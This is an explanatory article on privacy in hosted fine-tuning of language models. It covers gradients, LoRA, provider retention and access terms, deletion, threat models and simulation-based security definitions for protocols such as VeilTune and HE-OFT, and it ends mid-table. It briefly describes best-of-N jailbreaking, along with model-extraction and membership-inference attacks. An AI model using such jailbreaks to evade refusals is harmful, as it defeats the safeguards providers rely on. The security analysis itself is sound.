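# Privacy in hosted fine-tuning: what the provider can learn and what cryptographic protocols can guarantee

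## How hosted fine-tuning works

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing language model. A developer first trains a large model on an enormous amount of general text. Someone then trains it briefly on a few hundred or a few thousand examples of one task, which makes it better at that task. This requires expensive processors (GPUs) and engineers to keep them running, so several companies sell it as a service. In hosted fine-tuning, the customer sends its examples to the provider, which trains the model on its own computers and usually runs the finished model there too.

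The training examples are often confidential, such as medical notes, contracts, or unreleased source code. Cryptographers and chip makers have proposed ways for a provider to do the training without seeing them. Any such proposal raises three separate questions: whether the provider can see the computation while it runs, what someone could learn about the data from the trained weights and the model's later answers, and whether the provider actually carried out the training the customer paid for. A scheme can settle one of these without settling the others.

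### One job, from file to endpoint

Suppose a hospital wants a model to turn discharge notes into billing codes. Its staff collect old notes and the codes that human coders assigned to them in a file with one example per line. In the simplest layout in Google Cloud's *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models*, each line has two fields, a prompt (the note) and a completion (the codes). The file can be small; Google recommends at least 100 to 500 examples for its closed Gemini models.

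The hospital uploads the file to storage it rents from the provider, then sends a short request to start the job. According to Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning*, the request for a Gemini job includes the name of the base model (the pretrained model to be tuned) and the file's address. The customer can also set the number of epochs (full passes over the data), a multiplier for how far each update moves the weights, and the size of the adapter (the small set of new weights that the job produces). The provider's software then fetches the file and trains the adapter.

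During training, the hospital's program checks about every minute whether the job is still running. If the hospital supplied a second file of held-out examples, it can also watch the model's scores on them. The provider saves intermediate copies of the trained weights, known as checkpoints. At the end of a Gemini job, the customer receives two identifiers, one for the tuned model and one for its endpoint, a network address that accepts queries. The hospital then sends every new discharge note to that endpoint and gets the codes back, while the weights stay with the provider.

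Google Cloud charges for fine-tuning by the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training file times the number of epochs (passes over the file). To bill this way, a provider would need to know roughly how long the file was even if it couldn't read the contents.

Some jobs use other kinds of examples. In preference tuning, according to Google Cloud's overview of its methods, the customer sends pairs of responses to the same prompt and marks which one is better. In reinforcement fine-tuning, the customer sends prompts, often only a few dozen, and a grader, which is a program or second model that scores the tuned model's responses. The grader then contains much of the customer's know-how. Google either runs the customer's grading code in Google's sandbox or sends each response to a web service that the customer has set up on Google's cloud.

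### Inside a training step

Training software first cuts the text into tokens and replaces each one with a vector, a list of perhaps 4,096 numbers. The model passes these vectors through dozens of layers. Each layer multiplies them by large tables of numbers, called weights, and mixes in information from earlier tokens. A token's vector at an inner layer is called a hidden state. After the last layer, the model turns the hidden state into logits, one raw score for every token in its vocabulary, and a standard formula, softmax, converts these into probabilities for the next token.

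The loss measures how wrong those probabilities are. For one token it is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct next token. A p of 0.25 gives a loss of about 1.39, and a p of 0.9 gives about 0.11. In supervised fine-tuning the software usually counts the loss only over the completion, so the hospital's billing codes act as the labels. The gradient gives the rate at which the loss changes with each weight. An update moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and the software repeats this for the next batch.

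Gradients matter for privacy because they contain the data in altered form. Suppose a layer multiplies a hidden state h by a weight matrix W, and let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the output hW. The gradient with respect to W is then hᵀg, whose entry in row i and column j is the i-th number of h times the j-th number of g. So anyone who has the gradient for a single token can recover that token's hidden state up to a scaling factor. A real batch sums over many tokens, which obscures this information but doesn't remove it. At the logits, g is the model's probability for each token, with 1 subtracted from the correct token's entry. Only that entry is negative, so anyone who has g can read off the label.

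### LoRA

Full fine-tuning changes every weight in the model. Most hosted services offer something cheaper, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, which leaves the base weights frozen and trains a small addition to them. Where the base model computes hW, the tuned model computes

hW + hAB

where A is a tall, thin matrix and B a short, wide one. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it has about 16.8 million entries. A rank-16 adapter has an A of 4,096 by 16 and a B of 16 by 4,096, together 131,072 numbers, or 0.8% as many. The product AB is as large as W, but it can express only changes that pass through a bottleneck of 16 numbers. A full adapter has one such pair for each of the many matrices in the model that the provider chooses to adapt. (Many implementations also multiply hAB by a fixed constant.)

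Training normally starts with random numbers in A and zeros in B, so AB is zero and the tuned model is initially identical to the base model. The gradients are still computed from h and g, as (hA)ᵀg for B and hᵀ(gBᵀ) for A. These LoRA gradients are far smaller than a full gradient, but they depend directly on the customer's hidden states.

Because the adapter is separate from the base model, a provider can keep one copy of a large model and attach a different adapter for each customer. *Fine-Tuning Simplified* notes that this lets many training runs on one such service share a single pool of processors. The adapter is also a small file that someone can own, copy or delete, though it is useless without its base model.

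### Five things that may need protection

| Asset | In the hospital's case | Usual owner |
|---|---|---|
| Training inputs | Old discharge notes | The customer |
| Labels | The billing codes for those notes | The customer |
| Adapter | The weights that the job produces | The customer, though the provider may hold the only copy |
| Base weights | The pretrained model | The developer of the model, or public |
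| Later queries | Every new note after launch | The customer or its users |

The distinction between inputs and labels matters because some schemes hide one and expose the other. Labels can be more sensitive than inputs, as when a diagnosis is more damaging than the note about chest pain it is attached to. Labels don't always come from the customer. In Google's distillation jobs, a larger "teacher" model generates the answers, and Google stores the labelled dataset alongside the tuned weights.

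Ownership is least clear for the adapter. Together AI promises "custom models you own" in *Together Post-Training*, and a customer who can download the weights does own them in practice. With a closed base model, ownership means only that the provider promises to serve the adapter to no one else.

The base weights can belong to a third party. When a customer fine-tunes one of Anthropic's models on Amazon's cloud, Amazon runs the job, so both Anthropic's secret weights and the customer's data need protection. With an open-weight model, whose developer has published the weights, only the customer's data needs protection. A customer with enough GPUs and staff could then avoid the problem entirely by training the model on its own hardware.

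The queries users send after training can eventually contain more private text than the training file, because a fine-tuning job runs once while a popular model may answer queries for years.

### Three kinds of service

Hosted services differ in who holds the weights at the end and who runs the training program.

In the oldest arrangement, the customer uploads a training file to tune a closed model, as in the Gemini job above. The provider has the whole dataset before training begins, and because the base weights never leave its machines, it also receives every later query. The customer cannot move the tuned model elsewhere, so if the provider retires the base model, the customer has to start again from the training file.

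For the customer, managed training of an open-weight model is much the same until the last step. The customer uploads a file and picks a few settings, and the provider trains the model, but the customer then receives the finished weights. Google Cloud writes up to ten checkpoints to the customer's storage space, and the customer can export the tuned model and run it anywhere. The provider still sees all the training data, but the hospital can now keep its later queries entirely on its own machines.

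With a training-loop interface, the customer instead writes an ordinary program that runs on a machine without GPUs and calls a handful of functions on the provider's side. The best-known example is Tinker, from Thinking Machines Lab. According to the company's *Tinker*, `forward_backward` takes a batch of data and a loss function and computes the gradients, `optim_step` uses them to update the weights, and `sample` generates text from the current model. Another function saves the state of the run. Tinker trains only LoRA adapters, on open-weight models, and the customer can download the result.

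Thinking Machines Lab tells customers in *One Year of Tinker* (2026) that "Your data and training loop stay under your control." The customer does decide what to send, in what order, and when to stop, but the provider can still read the data it receives. The GPUs need the tokens to compute a gradient, so each batch arrives in readable form, and after one epoch the provider has received everything that an uploaded file would have contained. The main privacy gain is in reinforcement learning, where the customer can keep the grading environment on its own machines and only the environment's effects on training have to cross the network.

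### Who sells what in December 2026

OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service for GPT models, long the standard example of hosted fine-tuning. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company stopped accepting jobs on 7 May 2026 from organizations that had never run one, and on 2 July from those that had not queried a tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can create jobs until 6 January 2027. Existing tuned models will work only until OpenAI retires their base models, and the tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4.1 nano and o4-mini are scheduled for removal on 23 October 2026. Customers cannot export the weights of those models.

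Microsoft sells OpenAI's models through its own cloud service, Foundry, and has kept tuning available for longer. *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (davevoutila, 2026), a post on Microsoft's blog, advertised the company as the only place to tune GPT-4o from April 2026. Under Microsoft's mid-2026 retirement schedule, existing customers can train GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini until at least April 2027 and run the tuned models until October 2027. For everyone else, training on those models was due to end when the base models retired in October 2026. Microsoft moved a newer option, reinforcement fine-tuning of GPT-5, to "gated" general availability in May, so customers still need approval. That spring, it also offered tuning of four open-weight models in public preview, including Llama 3.3 70B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b.

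Amazon's main service for this is Bedrock. The list in AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock*, as it stood in July, consists mostly of Amazon's Nova models and Meta's Llama 3 family, plus a single model from Anthropic, Claude 3 Haiku, which dates from March 2024. Reinforcement fine-tuning on Bedrock reached open-weight models in February 2026, according to an announcement by AWS. A month later Amazon's other machine-learning platform, SageMaker, added 12 more, the largest of them gpt-oss-120b, according to AWS's *Amazon SageMaker AI now supports serverless reinforcement fine-tuning for 12 additional models* (2026). In AWS's *Customize a model with reinforcement fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* the company assures customers that their data "never leaves AWS's secure, governed environment". This is a promise about where the data sits, and the environment belongs to the provider.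 (How long providers keep such data, and who on their staff may look at it, depends on their terms of service.)

Google is the large company still extending tuning for closed models. It made supervised tuning of Gemini 3.8 Flash generally available on 20 November 2026, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*. Its announcements of three Gemini 4 models that month mention no tuning, so customers who want to tune a closed Google model must use one from the previous generation. Reinforcement fine-tuning is available for Gemini 3.5 Flash, according to Google Cloud's *About reinforcement learning fine-tuning for Gemini models*. Google also runs managed tuning jobs for more than twenty open-weight models, including its own Gemma 4, Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B and several versions of Llama.

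The growth in hosted fine-tuning is in training-loop interfaces for open-weight models. Thinking Machines Lab launched Tinker in October 2025 with 14 text-only models from the Qwen and Llama families. A year later it had added more than 20 models, the largest with about a trillion parameters, and promised that customers own their content and that the company never trains on it. Together AI now sells an interface for customer-written training loops, listed separately from its older managed jobs. Baseten, another hosting company, offers Loops, which has the same `forward_backward` and `optim_step` calls.

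Some customers have found small adapters insufficient. Thomson Reuters began with commercial models and simple LoRA tuning, but its technology chief told Lorica (2026), in *What I learned from companies training their own models*, that the models improved on the target tasks while their other abilities got worse. The company now takes an open-weight model, continues its pretraining on Thomson Reuters data, and then fine-tunes it in several stages. This uses far more of a company's text than a file of 500 examples, so a customer who does it through a host takes a greater privacy risk.

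## What the provider sees and keeps in an ordinary service

Hosted services encrypt their customers' data, but in an ordinary service the provider's own systems can decrypt it. According to OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance*, the company uses TLS 1.2 or higher for data in transit and AES-256 for data at rest. TLS, the protocol that secures web pages, prevents anyone listening on the network between the hospital and the provider from reading the data. AES-256 protects stored files from a thief who takes a disk or copies the files without the key.

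### Where the encryption stops

When a discharge note arrives, a server on the provider's side decrypts it. That server may belong to another company. OpenAI, for example, has the network firm Cloudflare decrypt requests to its American and European addresses. The provider's storage system encrypts the note again before writing it to disk, then decrypts it when the training job opens the file.

From then on the job needs the note in readable form, because the GPU has to do arithmetic on its tokens. AES is designed to destroy any arithmetic relation between a text and its encrypted form, so a GPU that multiplied AES-encrypted numbers would produce meaningless results. Homomorphic encryption preserves that relation. Sending token numbers instead of words doesn't hide the text, since anyone with the model's tokenizer can convert them back.

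Some services let the customer control the storage key. OpenAI offers this as Enterprise Key Management, and Microsoft lets customers add their own key on top of its default encryption for some tuned models. Withdrawing the key makes the stored copies unreadable, which is useful after a break-in or at the end of a contract. But the service has to use the key whenever it works with the stored data, and the contents are then in the provider's memory.

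### What the provider holds

As soon as the hospital uploads its file, the provider has the notes and billing codes. During training, the GPUs also compute hidden states, logits and gradients for every batch and soon overwrite them. The provider could save these, but it has little reason to, because it can recompute them from the file, the base weights and the job's settings, apart from rounding differences. Gradients become a separate privacy problem when a scheme hides the file from the provider and sends it gradients instead.

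Tinker also receives its customers' batches in readable form. Its provider, Thinking Machines Lab, handles customers' checkpoints too, according to InfoQ's *Thinking Machines Releases Tinker API for Flexible Model Fine-Tuning* (2025).

Checkpoints last longer than gradients. To resume training from one, the provider has to save the optimizer's state along with the adapter. Adam, the most common optimizer, keeps a running average of recent gradients for every trained weight, so a resumable checkpoint contains some information about the last few batches.

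The provider also keeps operating logs that record the account, settings, token counts and times of each job. OpenAI's abuse-monitoring logs may contain prompts, responses and the results of automated classifiers run on them. Once the model is in use, every new discharge note goes to the provider as a query, unless the customer has downloaded the weights and runs the model itself.

The contract governs what the provider may do with the data it can see, but the customer can't verify that the provider complies. An engineer with enough access to the training machines could copy the hospital's notes without the hospital noticing. The hospital can't check the training either, because the loss figures it sees come from the provider's computers. It can learn whether the finished model assigns codes well by testing it on new notes, but not whether the provider used all 500 examples or ran every epoch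 on the bill.

### OpenAI's retention rules

OpenAI publishes a table of how long it keeps data for each part of its API, the interface through which customers' programs reach its models. These were the entries that matter for fine-tuning in early November 2026:

| Part of the API | Used to train OpenAI's models | Abuse-monitoring logs | Other stored data | Zero Data Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
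| Fine-tuning jobs | No | 30 days | Until deleted | Not available |
| Uploaded files | No | 30 days | Until deleted, or until an expiry date the customer sets | Not available |
| Chat requests | No | 30 days | None, with some exceptions | Available with OpenAI's approval |

Under Zero Data Retention, OpenAI keeps the content of a customer's requests out of its logs. A hospital with this arrangement could send chat requests without leaving a stored copy, but its training file would stay on OpenAI's servers until the hospital deleted it. The service has to store some data to run a long job and serve the resulting weights, which would justify keeping the file until the job ends, but OpenAI chooses to keep it after that.

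OpenAI keeps logs for 30 days by default, but may keep them longer if the law requires it or if that is "reasonably necessary" to protect its services or anyone else from harm.

The "No" in the training column is also a default that customers can change. According to OpenAI's *Sharing feedback, evaluation and fine-tuning data, and API inputs and outputs*, an organization's owner can turn on sharing of fine-tuning data, which OpenAI may then use to evaluate and train its models. In return, OpenAI charges less for queries to models from shared reinforcement fine-tuning jobs. It asks customers not to share anything confidential.

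### Who may read the data

In July 2026, ConductAtlas, a service that archives companies' terms, captured OpenAI's description of how it handles business data. OpenAI gives access to stored API data to employees who need it for engineering support, abuse investigations and legal compliance, and to specialized outside contractors. It may run any business data through automated classifiers, "including to better understand how our services are used". It promises that a customer's tuned models are for that customer alone.

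Thinking Machines Lab's *Service Terms of Use*, last updated in January 2026, cover Tinker. Under these terms, customers license the company to access, host and copy their datasets as far as the service and the law require. The company promises not to train on the datasets. It may monitor customer content through "automated or manual review" to check that customers follow the rules. It gives access to confidential data only to employees and contractors who need it and have agreed to keep it confidential.

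The same terms forbid customers to upload health information, financial information or other legally sensitive categories, so the hospital could not send its discharge notes to Tinker without a separate enterprise agreement that overrides the standard one. In the main agreement, the company promises not to use customer content "to develop or improve our technologies", but the attached data processing agreement allows it to anonymize personal data and process the result for its own purposes. Under the contract, a dispute over how those two clauses fit together would go to arbitration in San Francisco.

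Microsoft also has to reassure customers about OpenAI, whose models it sells. In its terms for Foundry, Microsoft promises that training data is not available to OpenAI or to other customers, and that no one will train foundation models on it without the customer's permission. Under this promise, customers who tune OpenAI's models there need to trust Microsoft's staff and systems, but not OpenAI's.

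These terms apply to specific products, so they can differ within one company. Thinking Machines Lab also has a free research tier for its own models, and it reserves the right to train on prompts sent there (*TML Free Research API Tier Privacy Notice*, August 2026). A customer who remembers only that "Thinking Machines doesn't train on your data" could send a confidential file to the free tier by mistake.

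### How promises change

A court can override a retention policy. In 2025, in a copyright suit by the New York Times and other plaintiffs, a federal court ordered OpenAI to preserve content that it would normally have deleted within 30 days. According to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025), the order covered the consumer and Team versions of ChatGPT and API customers without Zero Data Retention. It did not affect API customers with Zero Data Retention, because OpenAI had stored none of their content. It also excluded the education version of ChatGPT and ChatGPT Enterprise, whose exemption the court confirmed at a hearing in May.

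OpenAI fought the order, and its duty to keep new data ended on 26 September 2025. That October, the company said it still held some user data from April to September because the plaintiffs continued to demand it. Only a small, audited legal and security team could access this data, and OpenAI had not handed it over to anyone.

Providers also change their own retention rules. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic began keeping all prompts and outputs of its strongest models for 30 days, on every platform that offers them. Business customers who had zero retention lost it for those models but kept it for older ones. Anthropic explains in *Data retention practices for Covered Models* that some attacks show up only across many requests, such as best-of-N jailbreaking, in which the attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request in the hope that one works. By default, no employee can read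 the stored conversations. A small set of approved reviewers can open them through a controlled route, for instance after an automated flag, and a tamper-proof log records each access.

Many regulated companies found this hard to accept. In September Anthropic announced a compromise, described in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026). The monitored conversations are stored in cloud storage that the customer controls, encrypted under the customer's own keys. Anthropic's automated systems scan them there and send any warnings to the customer's security team. Neither Anthropic's staff nor the cloud company's can read the conversations. Pogorelec's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) reported that the system was in public beta by late November. OpenAI's counterpart is called Private Safety Processing. Until the new system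 reached them, eligible customers could temporarily regain zero retention, though Anthropic's *Covered Models* allows the company to withdraw this concession.

OpenAI has reserved similar discretion. After written notice, it may declare particular models ineligible for Zero Data Retention, even for customers who have it, and in cases of severe risk its staff may then read the content that its classifiers flag. According to ConductAtlas' *Fine-Tuning Data Ownership and Retention*, on 28 May 2026 OpenAI also widened its grounds for keeping deleted ChatGPT workspace conversations past 30 days, which it could previously do only when legally required, to include the need to protect its services or other people. Thinking Machines Lab may update Tinker's terms at any time, and a customer who keeps using the service accepts the new version.

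Both the court order and Anthropic's rule mainly concern prompts and answers. Anthropic's rule probably doesn't affect any fine-tuning jobs, since the only Claude model that Amazon listed for tuning in July was the old Claude 3 Haiku. The court order is the more worrying precedent for training files. Some API customers were exempt because OpenAI had no stored copy of their data, but OpenAI offers no such arrangement for fine-tuning, so it would have the training files if a court ordered it to preserve them.

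### The dispute over who benefits

Anthropic's June rule set off a wider argument about whether AI companies profit from what their customers send them. A month later, Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, and Alex Karp, who runs the software company Palantir, warned businesses against relying on the leading labs. *While OpenAI and Anthropic battle over data privacy* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Nadella's argument that customers give the labs both money and the know-how they have to reveal to get useful answers. Some executives fear that this know-how will reach competitors through later models, or that the labs will build rival products. Many security experts told Forlini that a lab might learn how its customers operate, and improve its models accordingly, without training directly on their data.

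In September 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia, Palantir, and others restrict advanced AI model usage over privacy concerns* relayed a report by The Information that several large customers had limited which models their employees may use, and for which tasks. The customers were worried partly about metadata, the information about how they use a service, because outsiders can't easily find out exactly what it includes.

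OpenAI and Anthropic both state that they do not train on enterprise data by default. Anthropic also writes that it "has never trained on enterprise data without explicit permission, and never will". It says it introduced the 30-day rule to catch misuse that spreads over many sessions and accounts, including the use of credentials stolen from its own business customers. OpenAI says it collects metadata to understand how people use its services. Anthropic says it aggregates and anonymizes the metadata it collects and does not train models on it. Both companies also have a commercial reason to keep these promises, since they compete for banks, hospitals and law firms, which would be the first customers to leave if they broke them.

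A lab could keep its promise not to train on customers' documents and still gain from their business. For example, if its classifiers showed that thousands of law firms use its model to review leases, it could build a lease-review product. OpenAI's clause about understanding how customers use its services seems to leave room for this. Nobody outside the labs can check how much of it happens. The critics also have an interest, since Microsoft and Palantir would both gain if businesses bought fewer services directly from the labs.

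OpenAI's discount for customers who share their reinforcement fine-tuning jobs is one small piece of evidence about fine-tuning data in particular. It means OpenAI sees some value in such data. It also fits the denial, since a company that was already taking the data without permission would have less reason to pay for it.

### Staff, thieves and courts

Even if a provider honors its contract, the data remains exposed to its employees and contractors. OpenAI permits access for engineering support, among other reasons, so someone may legitimately open the hospital's data to fix a routine problem with a job. Tinker's terms also mention "third-party infrastructure", which means that some of the machines belong to another company.

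No provider can guarantee that intruders won't get in, and Thinking Machines Lab says in the notice for its free tier that it "cannot guarantee 'perfect security'". A customer may recover little after a breach, because Tinker's standard terms cap the company's total liability at $100 or the customer's last twelve months of fees, whichever is greater, with exceptions for things like gross negligence. An intruder who steals the hospital's login details can query its tuned model without breaking into the provider. Encryption at rest doesn't prevent this, because the system decrypts data for anyone with valid credentials.

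Retention periods matter because a thief can take only what is still stored. If the provider deletes logs after 30 days, a break-in exposes only about the last month of them, but a training file kept until someone deletes it could be years old and forgotten.

The last group is courts and governments. If the law requires Thinking Machines Lab to disclose a customer's confidential data, the company will give the customer advance notice where the law permits and reasonably cooperate if the customer asks a judge to keep the data confidential. A disclosure order that requires secrecy would remove that protection. Eligible OpenAI customers can choose the region where the company stores their data, but this doesn't stop OpenAI from reading it.

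### What deletion does

Deleting a training file removes the most readable copy of the data, but may not remove every copy straight away. Abuse-monitoring logs remain for their 30-day retention period. Thinking Machines Lab will destroy a customer's confidential material on written request, except for copies in its routine backups. When a Tinker contract ends, the customer normally has 30 days to download its data. The company may then delete the data, but doesn't commit to a deadline. In a Google distillation job, the labelled dataset produced by the teacher model is another copy that the customer has to find.

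Deletion leaves the trained weights exactly as they were. Suppose a patient asks the hospital to erase her records, and the hospital removes her note from the file. With plain gradient descent, the adapter's weights θ after T steps are

θ_T = θ_0 − η(g_0 + g_1 + … + g_(T−1))

where η is the size of each step and g_t is the gradient at step t. If the patient's note was in the batch at step 3, it contributed directly to g_3. A provider that had saved that contribution could add it back. But step 3 also moved the weights, and the training software computed g_4 and every later gradient from those moved weights, so the note influenced all of them a little. No simple subtraction undoes this. The sure remedy is to train again from the start without the note, which the hospital can do only if someone has kept the rest of the file.

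One note may have only a tiny influence on the model, or the model may be able to repeat parts of it word for word. In some cases, outsiders can recover training text from a tuned model. Until the hospital retrains, it should treat the adapter as a copy of the data in another form.

LoRA makes deletion fairly simple because training leaves the base weights unchanged. Deleting the adapter and all of its checkpoints removes whatever the training stored in the model, but not copies that someone has already downloaded or answers the model gave while it was running.

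This matters in practice for OpenAI's remaining customers because the company is winding down its service. Under OpenAI's schedule, a tuned model stops answering queries when its base model retires, but the training file can remain long afterwards. Unless the hospital set an expiry when uploading the file, it stays until somebody there deletes it. ConductAtlas points out that this can conflict with European data protection law, which lets an organization keep personal data only for as long as it needs it.

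## Threat models and what a protocol promises

In an ordinary service, little besides the contract limits what the provider does with the hospital's notes. A cryptographic protocol can replace part of that contract with a mathematical proof. The proof holds only against an attacker with the powers it assumes, and cryptographers call these assumptions the threat model. A protocol can therefore protect the notes from a provider that reads its own logs but not from one that alters its software.

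### Five attackers

An honest-but-curious provider, also called semi-honest, runs the agreed software faithfully but studies everything that passes through its machines. Suppose the hospital runs the first few layers of the model itself and sends the provider only hidden states. *Navigating the Designs of Privacy-Preserving Fine-tuning for Large Language Models* (Shi, Ouyang and Wang, 2025) tests what a provider could recover in this arrangement by training a second network to turn such hidden states back into text. Without extra defences, the recovered text scored 85 to 94 out of 100 on a measure of overlap with the original wording.

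A malicious provider may do anything. It could skip epochs or train a version of the model altered to memorize more. It can also abuse the customer's cooperation. *HE-OFT* (Kanpak, Sav and Küpçü, 2026) describes a scheme for groups of organizations in which each member holds a piece of a decryption key, and the members jointly decrypt the model's answers for one another when a server asks them to. A malicious server could send them an encrypted row of the model's weights instead of an encrypted answer, and they couldn't tell the difference because good encryption makes the two look alike.

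A curious customer wants the provider's weights. If the provider returns logits, a customer who chooses the vectors entering the model's final layer can recover that layer by solving linear equations. Kanpak and colleagues say this takes 769 queries for 768 input features. They also note that attackers extracted the final layer of a commercial language model through its public interface for a few tens of dollars.

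Collusion between servers is a risk when the hospital splits each number into random-looking pieces and sends them to different companies. One piece is useless alone, but two operators who combine theirs may be able to read the notes. The proof in *SecP-Tuning* (2025), a protocol that tunes a model on split data, assumes that an attacker controls at most one server.

Finally, an outsider may have only a login to the finished model. She could type the start of a discharge note with a neighbour's name in it and see how the model continues. She could also compare the model's answers on several versions of a record to guess whether the neighbour was in the training file, an attack called membership inference.

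These roles can overlap. For example, HE-OFT's main proof allows a curious server to collude with some of the curious members. Most proofs also assume that the attacker chooses whom to control before the run begins, so they don't cover a more powerful attacker who watches the run before choosing a machine to break into.

### Comparing the protocol with a trusted party

It is hard to turn "the provider learns nothing" into a precise definition of security, because the provider already knows that the notes are in English and concern patients. *How To Simulate It* (Lindell, 2017) explains the standard solution, starting with encryption. An encryption scheme is secure if an eavesdropper who has the ciphertext can work out no more than someone who received nothing. The person who received nothing can use only what they already knew, so the ciphertext gives the eavesdropper no extra information.

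For joint computations such as training, the comparison goes like this:

1. Imagine a trusted party that nobody can bribe, hack or subpoena. The hospital gives it the notes and the provider gives it a starting adapter. It trains in private, hands each side the result that side is entitled to, and forgets the rest. A precise description of what this party takes in and gives out is the *ideal functionality*.
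2. Run the real protocol, which has no such party, and record everything one participant sees: its own input, the random numbers it drew, and each message it received. This record is the participant's *view*.
3. Write a program, the *simulator*, that gets only that participant's input and the output the trusted party would have given it. The simulator has to produce a fake view.
4. Call the protocol secure if no efficient program can tell fake views from real ones. More exactly, let p be the probability that the program answers "real" when given a real view, and q the same probability for a fake one. The gap |p − q| must be negligible, which means that it shrinks faster than 1/n, 1/n² or any other such power as the key length n grows.

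Suppose the provider had a method for extracting a patient's name from its view. The method would work about as well on a fake view, because otherwise it would distinguish real views from fake ones, which step 4 rules out. The simulator made the fake view without seeing the notes, so the name must have come from the provider's own input and output. The provider would therefore have learned it from the trusted party too.

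### VeilTune's definition

Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *VeilTune*, write this out for fine-tuning. The customer holds a labelled dataset D. The provider holds a starting adapter θ_0, which may be new or already trained on the provider's own data. The trusted party runs T training steps, gives the finished adapter θ_T to the provider, and gives the customer nothing. Their Definition 3.1 requires two simulators, S_0 for the customer and S_1 for the provider, such that for every D and θ_0:

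S_0(D, L(D)) ≈ view_0(D, θ_0)

S_1(θ_0, θ_T, L(D)) ≈ view_1(D, θ_0)

The sign ≈ means that no efficient program can tell the two sides apart. The customer's simulator has no access to either adapter, so nothing the customer sees during training may depend on them. The provider's simulator has both adapters but not the dataset.

VeilTune meets the definition because the parties compute on random-looking shares of every number. The simulator fakes the customer's view by drawing random numbers. It does the same for the provider, except that it chooses the last message so that the shares add up to θ_T.

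The remaining term, L(D), is the leakage profile, which lists the facts the protocol may reveal. For VeilTune, these are the base model, which is public, the training settings, the length of each example in tokens, and the position of its mask. VeilTune uses a mask because it treats classification as filling in a blank. It turns a film review into something like "⟨review⟩ It was ___." and trains the model to prefer "great" or "terrible" in the blank. In a template that puts the blank between two texts, its position also reveals the length of each text.

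The length of an example can reveal something about its content. The inputs in the four datasets that Xie and colleagues used average 17, 56, 68 and 100 tokens, so an observer could probably guess which dataset was which. A very long discharge note suggests a long and complicated hospital stay. A customer can hide the lengths by padding every example to one public size, but this greatly increases the data sent. Even padding only to the longest example in each batch raised it from 22.6 to 42 gigabytes per step in one test.

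### Who receives the adapter

The ideal functionality also specifies who receives the finished adapter, which determines what even a flawless protocol reveals. A tiny version of the hospital's job would be one step of plain gradient descent on one token, with a rank-16 adapter whose matrix B starts at zero.

In VeilTune, **the provider** receives the trained adapter. This would suit a company that wants to sell a billing-code model to many hospitals and pays one of them for the use of its notes. After the step, A is unchanged and B equals −η(hA)ᵀg, which is minus the step size times the LoRA gradient for B. As with any single-token gradient, the provider can factor this to recover hA and the output gradient g up to scale. hA is a list of 16 mixtures of the numbers in the hidden state, so the provider has learned something about the note. The protocol is still perfectly secure, because the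 trusted party would have handed over the same B.

This information is harder to recover from a real job. VeilTune, for example, ran 100 or 150 steps on batches of 32 examples, with an optimizer that rescales every update. But the definition does not limit how much the provider can still recover, and the provider can test the adapter on texts of its choice as often as it likes.

**The customer.** Here the provider learns only what is in the leakage profile. In a scheme by Rho and co-workers that Xie and colleagues describe, the adapter stays encrypted under the customer's key. If the base model is public, the hospital gets nothing it couldn't have computed with enough GPUs of its own. If the base weights are secret, the factoring trick works in the other direction, because the hospital knows its own note, and hA and g are values that the provider's secret layers computed from it. Even a perfect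 protocol would therefore let the hospital learn a little about the base model. The hospital would also need the provider's help to use the adapter, so its later queries would need protection too.

A protocol can prevent the hospital and the provider from reading the adapter on their own, either by giving each a share of it or by leaving it encrypted under a key that nobody holds whole. HE-OFT takes the second approach. Each member organization trains on its own data and uploads an encrypted change to the model's final layer, and the server combines these changes without decrypting them. To answer a query, the server computes the label under encryption, and the members help convert the result so that only the member who asked can read it.

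The ideal functionality in HE-OFT gives each member one label per query, up to a quota. It also reveals how many examples each member has and which of two versions of the model the group adopted. No one receives the weights, but a member with enough labels can make an approximate copy of the model. Kanpak and colleagues found that an attacker needs three to five queries per weight for a copy with a fidelity of 0.90. A final layer with four classes and 768 features has 3,072 weights, so copying it would take roughly 9,000 to 15,000 queries. Members can reach that total sooner by pooling their quotas.

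Another test measured how much the layer itself reveals about individual records by giving a membership attacker the decrypted weights. The attacker scored between 0.49 and 0.53, where guessing scores 0.5. That is reassuring for one linear layer trained for 200 steps, but an adapter spread over dozens of layers has far more room to memorize.

### Hidden, harmless and correct

The imaginary trusted party also helps separate the questions that any private fine-tuning scheme raises. It provides *confidentiality of the computation* by working in private, but it sets no *limits on what the output reveals*. If two hospitals ask it for the average of their infection rates, each can work out the other's exact rate from the average and its own rate. The hospitals can prevent this only by asking for something less revealing, such as a rounded or noisy average.

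The trusted party also guarantees *correctness*, since it never cheats or makes mistakes. A real protocol can hide everything and still produce the wrong adapter, and VeilTune's definition, as written, does not rule this out. If the hospital and the provider exchanged no messages and trained nothing, each party's view would consist of its own input, which a simulator can copy, so both lines of the definition would hold.

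For deterministic computations, Lindell separately requires that the real output match the ideal one except with negligible probability. For randomized computations, he compares each party's view together with both parties' outputs. If he compared the views without the outputs, a protocol meant to give two people independent random samples could satisfy the definition while giving both the same sample.

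Xie and colleagues support VeilTune's correctness with experiments. Its adapters were 0.3 to 1.7 percentage points less accurate than adapters from ordinary training on the same examples, although on one dataset the protocol discarded about half of its steps because of arithmetic errors.

Systems can also offer correctness without confidentiality. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) points out that blockchains are designed to ensure that programs run correctly but don't by themselves hide anything. Proofs of correct computation can show that a given output came from a given program and input. A provider could use such a proof to convince the hospital that it had trained on all 500 notes in every epoch, but the adapter might still output one of them verbatim.

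### What the proofs assume

| Protocol | Whom the attacker may control | How they behave | What else the proof needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeilTune, by Xie and colleagues | The customer or the provider | They follow the protocol | A dealer who colludes with neither |
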